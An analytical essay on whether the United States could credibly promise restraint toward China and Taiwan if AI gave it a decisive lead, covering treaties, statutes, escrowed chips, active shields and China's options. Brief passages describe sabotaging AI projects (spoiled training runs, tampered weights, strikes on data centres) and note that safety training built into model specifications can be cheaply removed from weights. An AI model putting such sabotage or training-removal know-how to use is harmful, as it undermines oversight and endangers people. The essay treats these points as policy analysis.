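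In its Global AI Governance Initiative (2023), China's government objected to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and to using AI to interfere in other states' internal affairs. Its complaints about broken promises on AI concern chips. In May 2025 China and the United States agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs. The next day the US Commerce Department warned that using advanced AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei anywhere in the world might break American export rules. In June China's commerce ministry said this warning was one of the measures that had seriously undermined the Geneva agreement.

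Washington accused Beijing of the same thing over Chinese exports of rare earths. The joint statement from Geneva had not mentioned chips, so Beijing was complaining about the spirit of the deal rather than its text, much as Beijing has over the 1982 communiqué.

Officials would make such complaints whether or not they believed them, because an accusation of bad faith is easy to make and may win a concession. Xi has spent two years asking the United States to say that it "opposes" Taiwanese independence, which suggests that Beijing sees some value in American words. But that statement would discourage independence supporters in Taiwan and influence other governments as soon as a president made it, even if the next president took it back. Beijing may want statements it can use immediately much more than promises about what the United States will do in twenty years.

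## Could Washington bind itself to keep its word?

A twenty-year promise about Taiwan would outlast the administration that made it. Washington could try to bind later presidents through law or international institutions. Researchers have also begun to ask whether it could build limits into its AI systems and weapons that would make the promise hard or impossible for a later government to break.

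### Who can undo a promise?

Washington could give Beijing the same promise in four legal forms. They differ most in who can undo them.

| Form | Who makes it | Who can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communiqué | The president | The president, at once | The 1982 limits on arms sales |
| Executive agreement | The president, sometimes with authority from Congress | Usually the president | The 1981 accords with Iran |
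| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | The same | The Taiwan Relations Act |
| Treaty | The president, with two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president | The 1954 defence treaty with Taipei |

A president can drop a communiqué by announcing a new policy. An executive agreement normally binds the United States under international law, but if Washington breaks the agreement, the other side can rarely take the case to a court that could enforce it.

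The accords that freed 52 American hostages from Iran in January 1981 had mixed results. The United States pledged not to intervene "directly or indirectly, politically or militarily" in Iran's internal affairs, which is close to what Aschenbrenner would offer China. The United States still bombed Iran in June 2025 and went to war with it in February 2026. But the accords also created a tribunal in The Hague to decide financial claims, and a fund of Iranian money to pay Americans who won. Both governments used the tribunal for decades, and Americans collected more than $2 billion. Promises about money are easier to keep than promises about force, but the tribunal and the fund probably helped.

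A statute is harder to undo, because a president needs Congress to repeal it. But Congress probably cannot forbid a president to recognise Taiwan, as Beijing would want, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the president alone decides which foreign governments the United States recognises. The ruling also means that Congress cannot recognise Taiwan by itself, which should reassure Beijing.

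### The treaty that Carter ended

The Senate approved the defence treaty with Taipei by 64 votes to 6 in early 1955. The treaty had no end date, but either side could end it with a year's notice. It did not specify who in Washington could give that notice.

In a 1977 speech, reproduced by Teaching American History as *Speech on the Termination of the Sino-American Mutual Defense Treaty*, Senator Barry Goldwater objected to ending the treaty without the approval of the Senate or Congress. In July 1978 the Senate voted 94 to 0 to ask the president to consult it before changing policy on the treaty, and Carter signed the bill containing the request. That December he told congressional leaders of his decision to recognise Beijing only hours before he announced it.

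Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district court ruled for them, finding that historical practice required the Senate to take part in ending a treaty, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *Goldwater v. Carter*. An appeals court reversed that ruling, and in December 1979 the Supreme Court had the case dismissed without hearing argument. Four justices thought it was a political question that courts should leave to the other branches, according to the encyclopedia entry *Goldwater v. Carter*. Justice Lewis Powell disagreed but thought the members had sued too early. He noted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) that Congress had taken "no official action" and that the Senate had never held a final vote on a resolution claiming a say. Only Justice William Brennan would have upheld Carter's decision. The Court therefore left that decision in place without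 ruling that Carter had the power to end the treaty, which lapsed less than three weeks later.

Later presidents have left several treaties in the same way. Powell had left open what a court should do if Congress did act. In December 2023, Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new statute. Congress could protect a treaty with Beijing with a similar law. But no court has tested such a bar, and in 2020 the Justice Department argued that Congress cannot limit a president's power to leave a treaty.

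Chinese diplomats know how Carter ended the US defense treaty with Taiwan, since Beijing had demanded its end as a condition of normal relations. Carter broke no promise, because he gave the full year's notice it required. A treaty with China could require five or ten years' notice, which would give China time to prepare. But a president in a hurry could breach it, and a long notice period would help China less if its position worsened every year.

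### What Congress could block

The Taiwan Relations Act has lasted 47 years, nearly twice as long as the treaty it replaced. But it leaves so much to the president's judgment that Trump was able to hold back the $14 billion arms package. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*, Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk count this as the fourth major disruption of arms sales to Taiwan in 21 years.

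A bill before Congress, the Six Assurances to Taiwan Act, would reduce that freedom. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would let Congress review any move to pause or end arms sales, negotiate about them with Beijing, mediate over the island's sovereignty, change the American position on sovereignty, or press Taipei to negotiate. An arms ceiling agreed with China would qualify. The president would have to notify Congress and wait up to 60 days while it considered a joint resolution to block the move, according to Senator Merkley's office (*Curtis and Merkley Work to Codify Taiwan Six Assurances*). A House committee advanced the bill in 2025 as part of a larger package, Taiwan News reported. Its House sponsor, Krishnamoorthi (2026), refiled the *Six Assurances to Taiwan Act* as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

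The president could veto a resolution blocking a concession, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. The bill would therefore mostly give opponents two months to organise. But a minority of senators could stop a treaty, and the president would need Congress to amend the Taiwan Relations Act or to fund a large share of AI's benefits for China.

Recent legislation suggests that Congress would resist. Since 2017 it has passed 11 laws that refer to the Six Assurances, nine of them annual defence acts, although most express only the non-binding "sense of Congress". In May 2026 four senators from both parties responded to Trump's pause in arms sales with a resolution supporting the sales (Chalfant, *Senators pitch bipartisan affirmation of US-Taiwan ties amid arms sale pause*, 2026). In June a House committee voted 44 to 12 for a defence bill with up to $1 billion for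 Taiwan (Taipei Times, *US House approves Taiwan defense bill*, 2026).

The Senate committee's version of the defence bill would let the Pentagon set up a war reserve stockpile for Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Senate panel approves defense bill with Taiwan war stockpile provision* (2026). If the weapons remained American property until a war, as in a similar stockpile in Israel, they might not count as a sale and could fall outside an arms ceiling. In November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

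Congress finds it easier to vote money for Taiwan than to make a president spend it. In November Senate appropriators complained that the Pentagon had not used any of the $1 billion Congress had provided for Taiwan's security in fiscal 2026, and that the State Department was withholding $300 million in military financing. Their draft bill would require the Pentagon to explain its delay within 30 days of enactment, according to *美參院撥款草案編10億美元助台菲防衛 批對台軍售遲緩* in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN.

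### What Congress could entrench

Congress could also make a concession harder to reverse. If it wrote a ceiling on arms sales into the Taiwan Relations Act, a later president who wanted to sell more would have to persuade both houses to change the law. A statute would probably be the most durable of the four forms for a promise to limit arms sales.

But Beijing would be relying on Congress, the branch it has most reason to distrust on Taiwan. Congress could repeal the ceiling once the American advantage had grown, and might be glad to.

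Beijing could also doubt that Congress would hold a determined president to the law. In September 2026, the House voted 220 to 204 to direct Trump to withdraw American forces from the war with Iran, which had by then lasted nearly 200 days. Yeni Şafak's *US House passes war powers resolution to end Iran hostilities* reports that this was the third such resolution the House had passed, and that Representative Gregory Meeks said one of them had passed both chambers.

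### Can institutions restrain the strongest state?

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry thinks a dominant state can make its restraint believable by working through institutions it shares with weaker states. In *After Victory* (2001), he studied the settlements that followed the great wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945. The winner of such a war can dominate the other states, go home, or build institutions that limit what it can do with its power. He argues that building institutions often benefits the winner. Weaker states resist less when they have a say, so the winner has less need to coerce them. The winner also expects to decline one day, and institutions founded at the height of its power may still serve it then.

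Shared institutions reassure their weaker members partly because armies, budgets and careers come to depend on them, which makes leaving slow and difficult. Democracies can also reassure weaker states because foreigners can watch their policy debates and lobby them. After 1945 the United States was by far the strongest state in the world, but it put troops in Europe under an allied command. Since then its European allies have usually worried more that it would leave than that it would conquer them.

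Critics such as Randall Schweller reply that institutions restrain a dominant state only while it values them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming rebels there. Washington had already announced that it would stop accepting the court's general jurisdiction, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. NATO's survival fits both views, because the United States wanted the alliance for most of its history.

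Ikenberry's argument applies less well to the settlement with Beijing. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could keep its position, so it would have little need to prepare for decline. NATO also reassured its members, not the Soviet Union. A closer parallel is 1818, when the victors admitted defeated France to their councils, but those victors could still check one another.

A modest institution could still be useful. Washington and Beijing might set up a standing commission to hear complaints about arms sales, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union created in 1972 to discuss compliance with their arms treaties. Such a commission might have prevented some of the quarrels over the 1982 communiqué. But the 1972 commission could not stop President George W. Bush from leaving the treaty on missile defences in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been.

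### Restraint with a decisive advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) starts from the hardest case for Ikenberry, a United States with a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest ask how it could convince rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival as states. They doubt that AI will make such an advantage possible, but think fear of it could be enough to cause a preventive war.

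Two problems could undermine an American promise. In the *power-shift problem*, evidence and penalties that matter today may lose their force once the United States is far stronger. A fine of $100 billion, for example, might mean little to a country that AI had made enormously rich. In the *type-shift problem*, the government's aims change. Elections can bring in new leaders, as they did before the United States left the Iran deal, and leaders may want more once they can get it safely.

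The model has two possible American governments, a restrained one that would gain nothing from domination and an aggressive one that would benefit from it. Beijing cannot tell which it faces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a preventive war would leave each side 10 points worse off and that domination would be worth 100 points to the aggressive government.

Washington might first try a *sunk cost*, a loss it takes immediately whatever it does later, such as scrapping some warships. A restrained government would accept a loss of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive government would accept up to 110, because peace would spare it the war and also let it dominate later. It would therefore match any loss a restrained government would accept, and Beijing could not tell which kind of government it faced. Once taken, the loss would also give Washington no reason to hold back.

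With *tying hands*, by contrast, Washington incurs a penalty only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive government that gained 100 from dominating China would still come out 40 ahead after a penalty of 60, so the penalty would have to be at least 100 to hold it back. With a penalty that large, Beijing could trust the promise without knowing which government it faced.

The usual penalty for breaking a public promise is a damaged reputation. Patell and Guest think this penalty is probably too small to restrain a dominant state on its own.

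A promise about Taiwan would need a much smaller penalty, because breaking it would gain Washington much less. If recognising Taiwan were worth 3 to an American government, a penalty of 5 would prevent it. A government ready to dominate China could still break every promise at once and accept the penalty. But a government that merely wants to do more for Taiwan seems much more likely, and the penalty might well stop it.

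### How much assurance would be enough?

Beijing does not have to be certain of American restraint to avoid a war. In Patell and Guest's model, it holds back as long as

p ≤ c / V

Here p is the chance that the United States will dominate China, c is China's loss from a preventive war, and V is its loss from domination. If V is ten times c, China holds back from war only while it believes p is below 10 per cent.

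That chance depends both on whether the United States gains a decisive advantage and on how it would use it. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 per cent chance that Washington gets the advantage and a 30 per cent chance that it would then use it to dominate China. The overall risk is 15 per cent, so Beijing attacks. If American assurances halved the second figure, the risk would fall to 7.5 per cent and Beijing would wait. But if Beijing became certain that Washington would get the advantage, the risk would return to 15 per cent and Beijing would attack despite the assurances.

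Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is much more practical while rivals are uncertain. A rival might also expect to catch up eventually, so the assurance would only have to last until then. The condition is rather strict because it assumes a preventive war would work. If the war might fail to stop the United States, Beijing would tolerate a higher risk.

Losing any chance of unification with Taiwan would hurt Beijing much less than losing control of China, and perhaps less than a major war. If it would hurt less than a war, V is smaller than c, and Beijing would not fight even if it were sure that Washington would break its promise on Taiwan. Washington could then prevent a war without making that promise credible.

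### Rules inside AI systems

Some of Patell and Guest's measures are conventional, such as giving Congress more control over the use of force. Even these need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours.

Another proposal is to change the AI systems themselves. Developers write *model specifications*, documents that set out how a system should behave, and train the system to follow them. Washington could have developers add a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty, and require audits and a public process before anyone removed it. In the most ambitious version, every American system would refuse to help destroy another state, no matter who asked.

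Nobody knows how to make AI models refuse that reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training. The rule would have to carry over to successors that AI systems helped design. It might also have to restrict ordinary research, because discoveries made for other purposes could lead to new weapons.

For Taiwan, developers would also have to decide whose sovereignty the rule protected. If the specification treated the island as part of China, American systems might refuse to help defend it. If it treated Taiwan as a separate state, Washington would in effect have abandoned its position that the island's status is undetermined. Diplomats have left the question open since 1972, but a model asked to plan the defence of Taipei would have to help or refuse. A narrower rule, such as a ban on AI help with improving Taiwan's long-range missiles, could support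 a limit on arms sales. No such rule would stop a president from recognising Taiwan, because that does not require AI.

Beijing would need to verify that every advanced American system it knew about followed the rule, that nobody had altered the system since the inspection, and that there were no secret systems. Inspectors would have to test the models without learning how to copy them, and might have to track much of the computing power in the United States. Patell and Guest say the tools for testing models are still at an early stage.

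### Computing power held abroad

Patell and Guest consider Washington very unlikely to accept their other three mechanisms today, and these are more speculative. One is *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its promise. Escrow helped free the American hostages in Iran in 1981. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account in London, and Algeria released the money once the hostages had left Iran.

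That exchange took hours, but a promise of restraint would have to last for years. If Washington got its deposit back on a fixed date, an aggressive administration could wait for that date and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of AI chips abroad indefinitely, in a country that Washington has little control over. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Washington might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

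The deposit would have to be worth as much as what Washington could gain by breaking its word. If the gain were domination, that might be more than any government would hand over, and a deposit that seems enormous today could become trivial because of AI. Patell and Guest mention historical artefacts as a possible deposit, which AI would not make more abundant.

Escrow suits a promise about Taiwan better than one about China's survival. The threat of losing a tenth of America's AI chips might not deter a bid for domination, but it could easily deter a president from exceeding a ceiling on arms sales to Taiwan. The host could check official arms sales against public notices. It would be reluctant to destroy such valuable chips over one disputed sale, so the agreement should set smaller penalties. The host might, for example, switch off 1 per cent of the chips for a year for every $1 billion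 in sales above the ceiling.

Washington and Beijing would still have to find a host that both trusted. Switzerland and Singapore are possible hosts, but both have strong reasons to avoid angering the United States. Beijing would also need to verify how many chips the United States had elsewhere, because the deposit would not constrain Washington if it could easily do without those chips. Washington would have to replace the deposited chips as they became obsolete.

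### Weapons that cannot strike first

*Active shields*, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in the 1980s, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. If most of the American arsenal worked this way, the United States could defend itself but would find it very hard to destroy China's forces in a surprise attack. A simpler version would be a missile that disables itself if it enters Chinese airspace. It would only need to track its own location, whereas a true active shield would have to detect whether an attack had occurred.

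Active shields could protect China's survival but weaken Beijing's position on Taiwan. Defensive weapons that could not threaten the mainland might still defeat an invasion, which would give Taiwan's voters less reason to be cautious about independence. The two governments would also have to decide whether American weapons could fire in response to an attack on Taiwan or a blockade. Beijing would want them to stay locked, but Washington would then be giving up the island's defence.

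Limits on where weapons work might be useful in an arms agreement. Washington could sell Taiwan missiles that work over the strait but not over the mainland. Beijing would object less to these sales, but Taiwan could not use the missiles against the ports and launchers that China would use in an invasion. China might also try to disable the missiles by feeding them false location signals.

To trust active shields, Beijing would have to inspect the weapons, make sure nobody could remove the limits later, and check that the United States was not building unrestricted replacements. For weapons sold to Taiwan, it would also need the cooperation of Taiwan's armed forces, which would be reluctant to let China inspect missiles they might have to fire at it.

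### Automatic penalties

Patell and Guest's last mechanism would automatically punish an American first strike. If sensors detected an attack, a switch might cut the power to important military data centres, either for a set time or permanently. The United States could avoid the penalty by building new systems without the switch, so Beijing would need to be able to find those too.

Patell and Guest compare this to the "snapback" in the Iran nuclear deal. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, after leaving the deal, but most of the Council rejected its right to do so. When Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, the sanctions formally returned, but China and Russia refused to recognise them. So even an automatic penalty depended on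 governments agreeing that the trigger was valid.

A machine would not need that agreement, but it could make a disastrous mistake. An enemy might fake the signs of an American attack so that the machine would shut down American data centres just before the enemy's own attack. Washington would therefore want a way to cancel the penalty, and Beijing would expect a dominant United States to use it.

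A switch that responded only to a first strike would do nothing if Washington recognised Taiwan or sold it too many weapons. A legal clause would be a simpler way to back promises on recognition and arms sales. If the settlement limited how many AI chips China could run, each $1 billion of American arms sales above an agreed ceiling could raise that limit by a set amount. Beijing could see the breach in public notices and respond without needing anyone's permission. But China would have to be able to obtain and use the extra chips quickly, and a dominant United States might be able to prevent that.

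## What could Beijing do instead of accepting?

A Chinese leader might sign a deal even without believing any of Washington's promises. Disbelief is a reason to refuse only if Beijing has a better alternative, and how good its alternatives look depends on what it believes about the American lead.

| Option | What Beijing would have to believe about the lead | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and comply | It is decisive and will last | Washington demands more later |
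| Accept and rebuild | It is decisive now but will fade | Inspectors find out |
| Stall and catch up | It will not become decisive before China closes the gap | China guesses wrong and bargains later with less |
| Enlarge nuclear forces | It cannot defeat a large, well-hidden arsenal | Building takes years |
| Sabotage American AI | It will soon be decisive, and an attack can still stop it | Retaliation and war |
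| Move on Taiwan | It will soon put the island out of reach | War, perhaps without slowing American AI |

Beijing could combine several of these options, for example by signing an agreement, building more warheads and trying to steal American models in the same year.

### Signing, or playing for time

Full compliance makes sense if China expects to stay behind no matter what it does. If it expects the American lead to fade, it would do better to sign and keep the means to recover. Germany did this after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles banned it from having tanks or an air force, so in the 1920s it secretly trained crews for both in the Soviet Union. In 1935 it rearmed openly, and the victors did not stop it.

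Beijing could sign a deal and plan to rebuild its power later. China would probably keep its engineers, power stations and much of its chip industry under any AI limits it was willing to sign. Waiting would be even easier on Taiwan, because a guarantee of the status quo would not require China to scrap any landing ships. Washington would foresee this and want strict inspections. The plan would fail if American AI could detect any Chinese attempt to rebuild, or improved so fast that China never caught up.

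A government that expects to catch up soon has less reason to sign an agreement. Karl Mueller of RAND describes such a strategy in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Beijing might let the Americans reach AGI first, copy what they had built, and expect to put it to use faster than they could. It might also doubt that Washington could control and use a privately owned AI. With this plan, China would want to spy on American laboratories rather than destroy them.

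Stalling is a sensible choice for Beijing today because American models are only four to nine months ahead. It would become a bad one if AI began to improve itself quickly. Stealing a model would not give China the chips to run millions of copies, so China would lose its leverage while the talks were still going on.

### Would more nuclear weapons be enough?

China might also be able to protect itself without matching American AI. James Fearon, whose models explain why a declining state might attack, doubts in the same collection that AI would cause that kind of decline. To escape retaliation, the United States would have to destroy nearly every Chinese warhead at once or intercept nearly every one that China launched. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, without a full rehearsal. China could respond with decoys, launchers that move at random, and command systems cut off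 from outside networks. It could also hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the United States. Fearon points to North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

He grants that an AI able to control officials' minds would be different, though he suspects that there might then be at least five worse problems than nuclear weapons.

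Beijing would find it harder to protect its claim to Taiwan than to defend the mainland. Fearon compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even with a weaker army. Chinese leaders probably care more about Taiwan than American leaders do, so a larger nuclear arsenal could help them resist demands over the island. It would help them less in taking the island, because they would have to be the first to raise the risk of nuclear war.

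*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of dominance. Under "subnuclear dominance", the United States could cripple China's infrastructure or defeat its conventional forces, but China could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, which it could not do under a "strategic monopoly". Subnuclear dominance seems much easier to achieve. Under it, the Communist Party would remain in power but probably be unable to take Taiwan, and building more warheads would do little to change that.

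The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 600 nuclear warheads in 2024 and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. This build-up began before most officials had heard of superintelligence, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing thinks about AI. But by expanding its arsenal, China has already started on the option that would protect it best if Fearon is right.

### The argument over sabotage

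AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google head Schmidt and Wang, who founded a company that supplies training data, think Beijing would not wait to find out how dominant the United States became. In their view, an American superintelligence would threaten China's survival because Washington could either use it against China or lose control of it, which would endanger everyone.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think AI projects are easy to damage. Hackers could quietly spoil a training run, insiders could tamper with a model's weights, and missiles could destroy a data centre. Burying the data centres would make construction take three to five times as long, and China could sabotage that too. Any state that tried for a monopoly should therefore expect its rivals to disable the project first. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction,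 and believe it already describes the relationship between the United States and China.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a more conditional argument. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this. On those assumptions, Katzke and Futerman reply, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might risk a limited attack to stop it. They name three ways out:

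- China does not know what superintelligence could do. But then it is not racing, and the United States has no need to.
- The United States keeps its progress secret, which is very hard with such large data centres and so many employees.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. That requires a close race, without the comfortable lead that advocates want.

Tight security doesn't solve the problem either, because China has more reason to attack if it can't keep up by stealing American research.

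Burdette and Demelash (2025) at RAND analysed three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same conclusion. The newsletter Import AI quotes the four factors in the analysis: what shift in power a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway. A government could easily be alarmed by the expected shift in power and still hold back because an attack might fail or bring heavy losses.

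These positions conflict less than they seem to. Katzke and Futerman describe what would happen if superintelligence gave a decisive advantage and Beijing knew it, while Burdette and Demelash ask how likely a war is overall. Hendrycks and colleagues count hacking a training run as sabotage, and such an attack need not start a war, so sabotage could be frequent even if the risk of war is low.

They do disagree about how much an attack would achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument depends on an attack being easy and effective, and the evidence is mixed. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which shows that such buildings are easy to hit. But Iran was already at war with the United States, and the buildings were not on American soil. The best-known preventive strikes on weapons programmes, against Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025,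 all hit countries without nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not attack it, although China had no bomb and the American arsenal was enormous.

China would also need to sabotage several American companies at about the same time, since delaying one would only move another into first place. A six-month delay across all of them would erase much or all of today's American lead, but it would barely reduce the enormous lead that the settlement proposals assume. So sabotage would work best early, when Beijing has the least reason to risk it.

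Burdette and Demelash also found that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a country trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a rival's. This counts against stalling, because the United States might attack China if China had nearly caught up.

Beijing could answer an American offer by proposing that both governments hold back from the race and verify each other's restraint, as Katzke and Futerman recommend. It would have to do so before the United States had won. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their invented example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these figures, China should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the United States will do the same.

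The low threshold depends on valuing racing alone at only 2, and an American president who expected to win safely would value it much more highly. Verification is also in dispute. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

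### Do Chinese leaders expect superintelligence?

Beijing will not take desperate measures against a danger it doesn't see. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the case for sabotage into three claims and gives his own confidence in each. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, and Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.)

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence: about 70 per cent.
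2. If so, China will attack American AI and delay it by at least six months: about 60 per cent.
3. If so, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war: about 60 per cent.

Multiplying these estimates together gives about 25 per cent. The first two matter most for Beijing's choice, and their product is 42 per cent. The estimates are one researcher's guesses from 2025, and he notes that they are not fully independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response.

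Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American progress closely, but he is less sure that they could predict its effects, since no government has experience of such a technology. He sees the danger in progress that takes months or a few years, because China might notice a sudden jump too late, and might keep up with very slow progress and have nothing to fear. Even then, Beijing would have no obvious moment to act, because American companies would add chips and train larger models a little at a time.

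He also reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Beijing's conduct fits this. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, but he stressed practical uses. That August the government published a plan to spread AI through the economy, aiming to have AI agents and devices in use almost everywhere by 2030. For much of 2026 it discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. If Beijing had expected superintelligence to decide its fate within two years, it would surely have taken the chips.

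Beijing might have refused them if it expected a longer contest and wanted its own chip industry first, so the refusal is weaker evidence of what it expects in the 2030s. Some Chinese companies are openly ambitious. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the real goal. But nothing American officials have said about the planned "Super Intelligence Dialogue" suggests that China fears American domination.

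Chinese leaders probably take AI very seriously as an industry and a source of accidents, but much less seriously as a weapon that could end their rule. If Delaney's first figure were 40 per cent instead of 70, his total would fall to about 14 per cent.

Beliefs can change quickly, and Chinese officers have been watching American laboratories for years. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power, even though a company built it.

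If Chinese leaders did come to believe in a decisive American lead, they would probably become more aggressive. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants in RAND exercises on the American response to AGI wanted a more aggressive policy when they expected a first-mover advantage. Players in a game risk nothing, so both results probably overstate what leaders would do. But they still suggest a problem for the plan to win first. Washington wants Beijing to believe in American dominance strongly enough to settle, but that belief would also make Beijing consider an attack.

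In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as the main danger. They propose making American AI resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival would gain less by attacking. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, instead of rivals threatening to attack each other's AI.

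### Moving on Taiwan before the lead is complete

China could strike at American AI through Taiwan, whose factories supply most of the chips American AI uses. TSMC, the island's main chipmaker, made its first wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Arizona in October 2025, but they had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC kept its newest process, two-nanometre, in Taiwan and planned to start three-nanometre production, the previous generation, in Arizona only in the second half of 2027. On that schedule, Taiwan would still make most of the world's advanced AI chips in late 2026 and nearly all of the newest ones.

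A blockade could shut down Taiwan's chip production within weeks, without Beijing having to capture the factories. Taiwan imports almost all its energy and stores only about two weeks' supply of the natural gas that generates much of its electricity.

Attacking Taiwan would be a poor way to stop an American lead if superintelligence were close. The United States already has millions of AI chips in its data centres, and an attack would not disable them. If those chips were enough to build a decisive system within a year, China would have started a war and lost the race anyway. The war would also end any American interest in slowing down. China would lose chips too, since Nvidia's processors for the Chinese market are also made in Taiwan.

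The chips matter more if the race is slower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 20. The American stock doubles every year, with nine-tenths of the new chips coming from Taiwan, while China adds 10 units a year from its own factories. After two years the United States would have 400 units and China 40, a ratio of ten to one. If China cut off Taiwan's chips at the start, and the United States kept getting 10 units a year from other factories, the United States would have 120 units, or three times China's total. China would be much less far behind, but it would still have only 40 units.

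The example leaves out better software, which could let the United States keep advancing with the chips it already had, and new factories outside Taiwan. TSMC eventually wants about 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity in Arizona, and each new plant there would make a blockade less damaging to the United States. So if Beijing ever meant to use the chip supply as a weapon, it would do better to use it soon.

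Chips alone would be a strange reason to start such a war, but Beijing already has another reason to fight. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy expects a state's motive for preventive war to grow with how fast it thinks it is declining, how far behind it expects to end up, and how likely it thinks a later war is. A growing American lead would affect the first two. The likelihood of a later war over Taiwan depends partly on Beijing itself. A leader who thought he would have to fight eventually might decide to do so while he could still win, and see the damage to American AI as an added benefit.

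That makes an attack on Taiwan more likely than one on data centres in Texas, at least if Beijing doubts that Americans would fight for the island. But attacking Taiwan could also lead to an attack on the data centres, because, as Delaney notes, strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish once a war over Taiwan had begun.

For now, the temptation to invade is probably weak. An invasion could fail, and failure might bring about the formal independence that Beijing fears most. Beijing's leaders also have no reason to hurry if they do not expect superintelligence soon.

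### The case for accepting

If the United States did become dominant, most of these alternatives would disappear, because sabotage would come too late, an invasion would fail, and stalling would gain China nothing. Beijing would have to either accept terms it doubted or go without an agreement.

Japan faced a choice like this in August 1945. Its government wanted a promise that the emperor would keep his throne. The United States replied only that his authority would be subject to the Allied commander and that the Japanese people would eventually choose their form of government. Some ministers thought this too vague, but Japan faced more atomic bombs and an invasion if it refused. It surrendered, and the emperor kept his throne. Unlike Japan, China would have nuclear weapons, so it would have less reason to accept whatever it was offered.

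Beijing might need little trust in Washington to accept a guarantee on Taiwan. In the earlier example, with the United States dominant, a guarantee that held was worth 3 to Beijing and having no deal was worth 1.5. If Washington broke the guarantee, Beijing would be back at 1.5, so even a small chance that it held would make signing worthwhile. If complying, perhaps with inspections, made signing worth 0.5 less either way, Beijing would need to think the guarantee had at least a one-in-three chance of holding. It would need much more confidence only if its concessions left China worse off after a broken promise than if it had never signed.

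Beijing might also reason that a dominant United States would gain more from other pursuits than from ruining China. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that lets Washington get its way from one that lets it do so while losing and risking almost nothing. If Washington had only the first, a confrontation would divert resources from a booming economy, end trade with China, and put some American cities at risk if a few Chinese warheads survived. Americans would then have a selfish reason to keep their word, and Beijing could count on that even if it doubted their goodwill.

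Patell and Guest argue that a modest assurance might be enough to prevent a war if Beijing doubted that the lead would be decisive or lasting. But Beijing would then give up little in return. It might promise not to attack while the agreement lasted, in exchange for Washington's promise not to recognise Taiwan. It would not dismantle its AI programme to protect itself from a superintelligence it did not expect.
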